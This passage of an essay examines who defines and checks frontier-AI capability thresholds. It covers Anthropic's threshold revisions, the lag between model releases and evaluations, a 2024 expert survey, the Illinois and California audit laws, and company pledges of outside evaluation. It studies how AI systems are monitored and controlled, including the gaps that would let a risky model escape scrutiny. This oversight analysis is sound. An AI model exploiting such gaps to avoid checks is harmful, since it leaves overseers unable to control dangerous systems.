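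The people who revise a definition also need reasons that don't depend on the verdict they want. Regnault had nothing to gain from mercury's failure, but a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it has a great deal to gain, and outsiders can't see which of its reasons mattered most. Anthropic removed its lower threshold for AI research two weeks after acknowledging that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

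Anthropic's record also supports the other side, though. The company reworded the same threshold in July 2026 and declared in November that it had been met, so the rewording didn't let the company avoid that finding. Readers can judge any revision by asking whether the revisers would have accepted the same reason if the latest model had fallen on the other side of the threshold. The revisers could make the answer easier to check by publishing, before each round of tests, which results would lead them to change the definition.

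Testing also has to keep pace with the models. The seventy years between De Luc's measurements of boiling water in 1772 and Regnault's did no harm, because the boiling point hadn't changed. Leading models, however, took only eight months to go from failing most of SWE-Bench Pro to passing most of it. METR's examination of Anthropic's July models took eleven weeks and came out in November, after the company had released a newer model. Anthropic's new waiting period before it uses a frontier model to improve later ones is only 14 days. If people correct a definition once every few months, it may always describe older models instead of the current ones.

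One reply is that evaluators can prepare ahead by writing tests for abilities that no model has yet and using older, weaker models to find faults in those tests. AI systems can also do some of the work, as when METR used one to review GPT-5's reasoning. The other reply is to slow the pace of new models. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would be about long enough for another examination like METR's. No company has yet committed to waiting that long, so for now the pace is a stronger objection to iteration than the lack of tests.

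The case for iteration is therefore strongest where a test is quick, its result is hard to dispute, and crossing the threshold triggers a safeguard. Thresholds for finding and exploiting software flaws come close to meeting these conditions. The case is weakest for a red line against creating a model at all, because missing even one crossing may be unacceptable.

### What experts wanted in 2024

An outside authority could at least bring the independence that a company lacks when it revises its own thresholds. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about this in September and October 2024, before most of the events described above. The survey was a joint project of the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and researchers at Oxford.

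Of the 379 people invited to take part, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. In total, 166 people from universities, governments, companies and civil society took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The table shows the average ratings for statements about who should set thresholds and who should check them.

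| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| State actors should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 0.89 |
| AI companies should verify this themselves | 0.79 |
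| Governments and companies should set thresholds jointly | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The first statement got the highest rating in the whole survey, and the last got the lowest. Participants worried most that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also feared that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that weak evaluations made capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). An independent authority would help with the first two worries but not the third, because it would have to use the same evaluations.

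Participants wanted thresholds to be updated frequently (1.47), which suggests that many already expected definitions to need correcting. They were much less sure that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by training compute, and next most about whether crossing a capability threshold should be able to trigger a pause in development.

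People from companies also gave less support than others to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (an average of 0.5, compared with 1.33). They slightly disagreed with deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others mostly agreed (0.70). So the people who would have to apply Koessler and colleagues' method supported it less than the others did. These figures need some caution, because comparing two groups on 98 statements would produce about five apparently significant differences by chance.

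The survey's organisers acknowledge that it has broader weaknesses. Only 116 people finished it, and the organisers never asked whether thresholds were a good way to govern AI. The results are better evidence of what people in the field found reasonable in 2024 than of what would work. A parallel public consultation drew only 45 participants, some of whom doubted that people could agree on how to estimate the probability of harm.

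### Illinois and California

Two years later, outsiders had gained a larger formal role. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit.

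The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the starting date as the later of 1 January 2028 and 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer. Auditors must be able to see everything they reasonably need, including anything the developer has redacted from published documents. The published version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, prohibits a developer from tying the auditor's pay to the result and prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other.

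But each developer defines its own capability thresholds, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". So an auditor can't decide that a threshold is too high, or replace the company's test with a better one.

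The wording of a threshold determines whether an auditor can decide that a model has crossed it. If a framework names a test and a cut-off, the auditor can look up the score, and a developer that did nothing after its model exceeded the cut-off has plainly departed from its framework. If the framework refers to a "substantial" acceleration, the auditor can probably check only that the right people met and recorded their reasons. A developer can therefore limit its auditor's power by writing vaguely. Legislators could prevent this by requiring an indicator for every threshold, but the bill does not require one.

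The Illinois bill specifies the severity half of a risk threshold but gives no number for the probability. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It describes the risk of one only as "foreseeable and material". Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability levels from risk thresholds, but anyone doing so with this bill would still need to choose what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

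Developers will publish only a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, so officials may be unable to check whether the auditor misread the evidence.

California took a different approach with Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until the start of 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported.

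Outsiders in California are thus freer to choose how they measure a model than auditors in Illinois, who start from the developer's framework. But no developer has to hire a verifier, and the law sets no consequence if a verifier finds a model too capable. If somebody sues over harm from a model, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have published standards for assessing AI models, including advanced safety standards beyond the legal minimum. That commission could have ended up revising tests as models improve. The agency in the final law will regularly revise its criteria, but those criteria determine who may be a verifier, not which capabilities are dangerous.

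The California law begins to create the accredited third parties that experts favoured in 2024. It also leaves a conflict of interest in place, since verifiers may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess. Companies may choose not to hire a verifier with a reputation for harsh findings.

### Pledges by the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that on 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

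Embedded evaluators could see test results as they arrive instead of months later, which would help testing keep pace. But a pledge of access doesn't change who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say. Outside reviewers receive an almost unredacted report, have 30 days to respond, and may publish their disagreements, including objections to what Anthropic has withheld from the public.

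Anthropic controls when its main duty to get a review begins, because the duty covers only models that Anthropic "conclude[s]" are over the AI research threshold. If a company wrongly thought its model was below the threshold, that rule would not require it to ask the people most likely to correct it. This is partly offset because the trust can demand a review at any time, and METR reviewed the August report before Anthropic had declared the threshold met.

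Anthropic doesn't consider this arrangement ideal. Its policy recommends that third parties govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Outsiders would then have the final decision, which the September pledges don't give them.

The White House accord also leaves the decision with the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its procedures, not whether a model has become too dangerous. The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could legally release a model even if an auditor objected.

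Among these authorities, the European Commission comes closest to having the final word, because it can evaluate a model itself, designate it as posing systemic risk and amend the thresholds. Other governments could create a body with similar powers. Besides independence, it would need staff who could run the tests themselves and access to unpublished evidence, since it would often have to guess if it relied on documents as heavily redacted as METR's report. It would also need a rule for whether a model can stay in use during its review. A developer would gain from every delay if its model stayed in use until the verdict. Requiring the developer to wait would let the body take eleven weeks over a hard case, but would also put it under heavy pressure to finish sooner.
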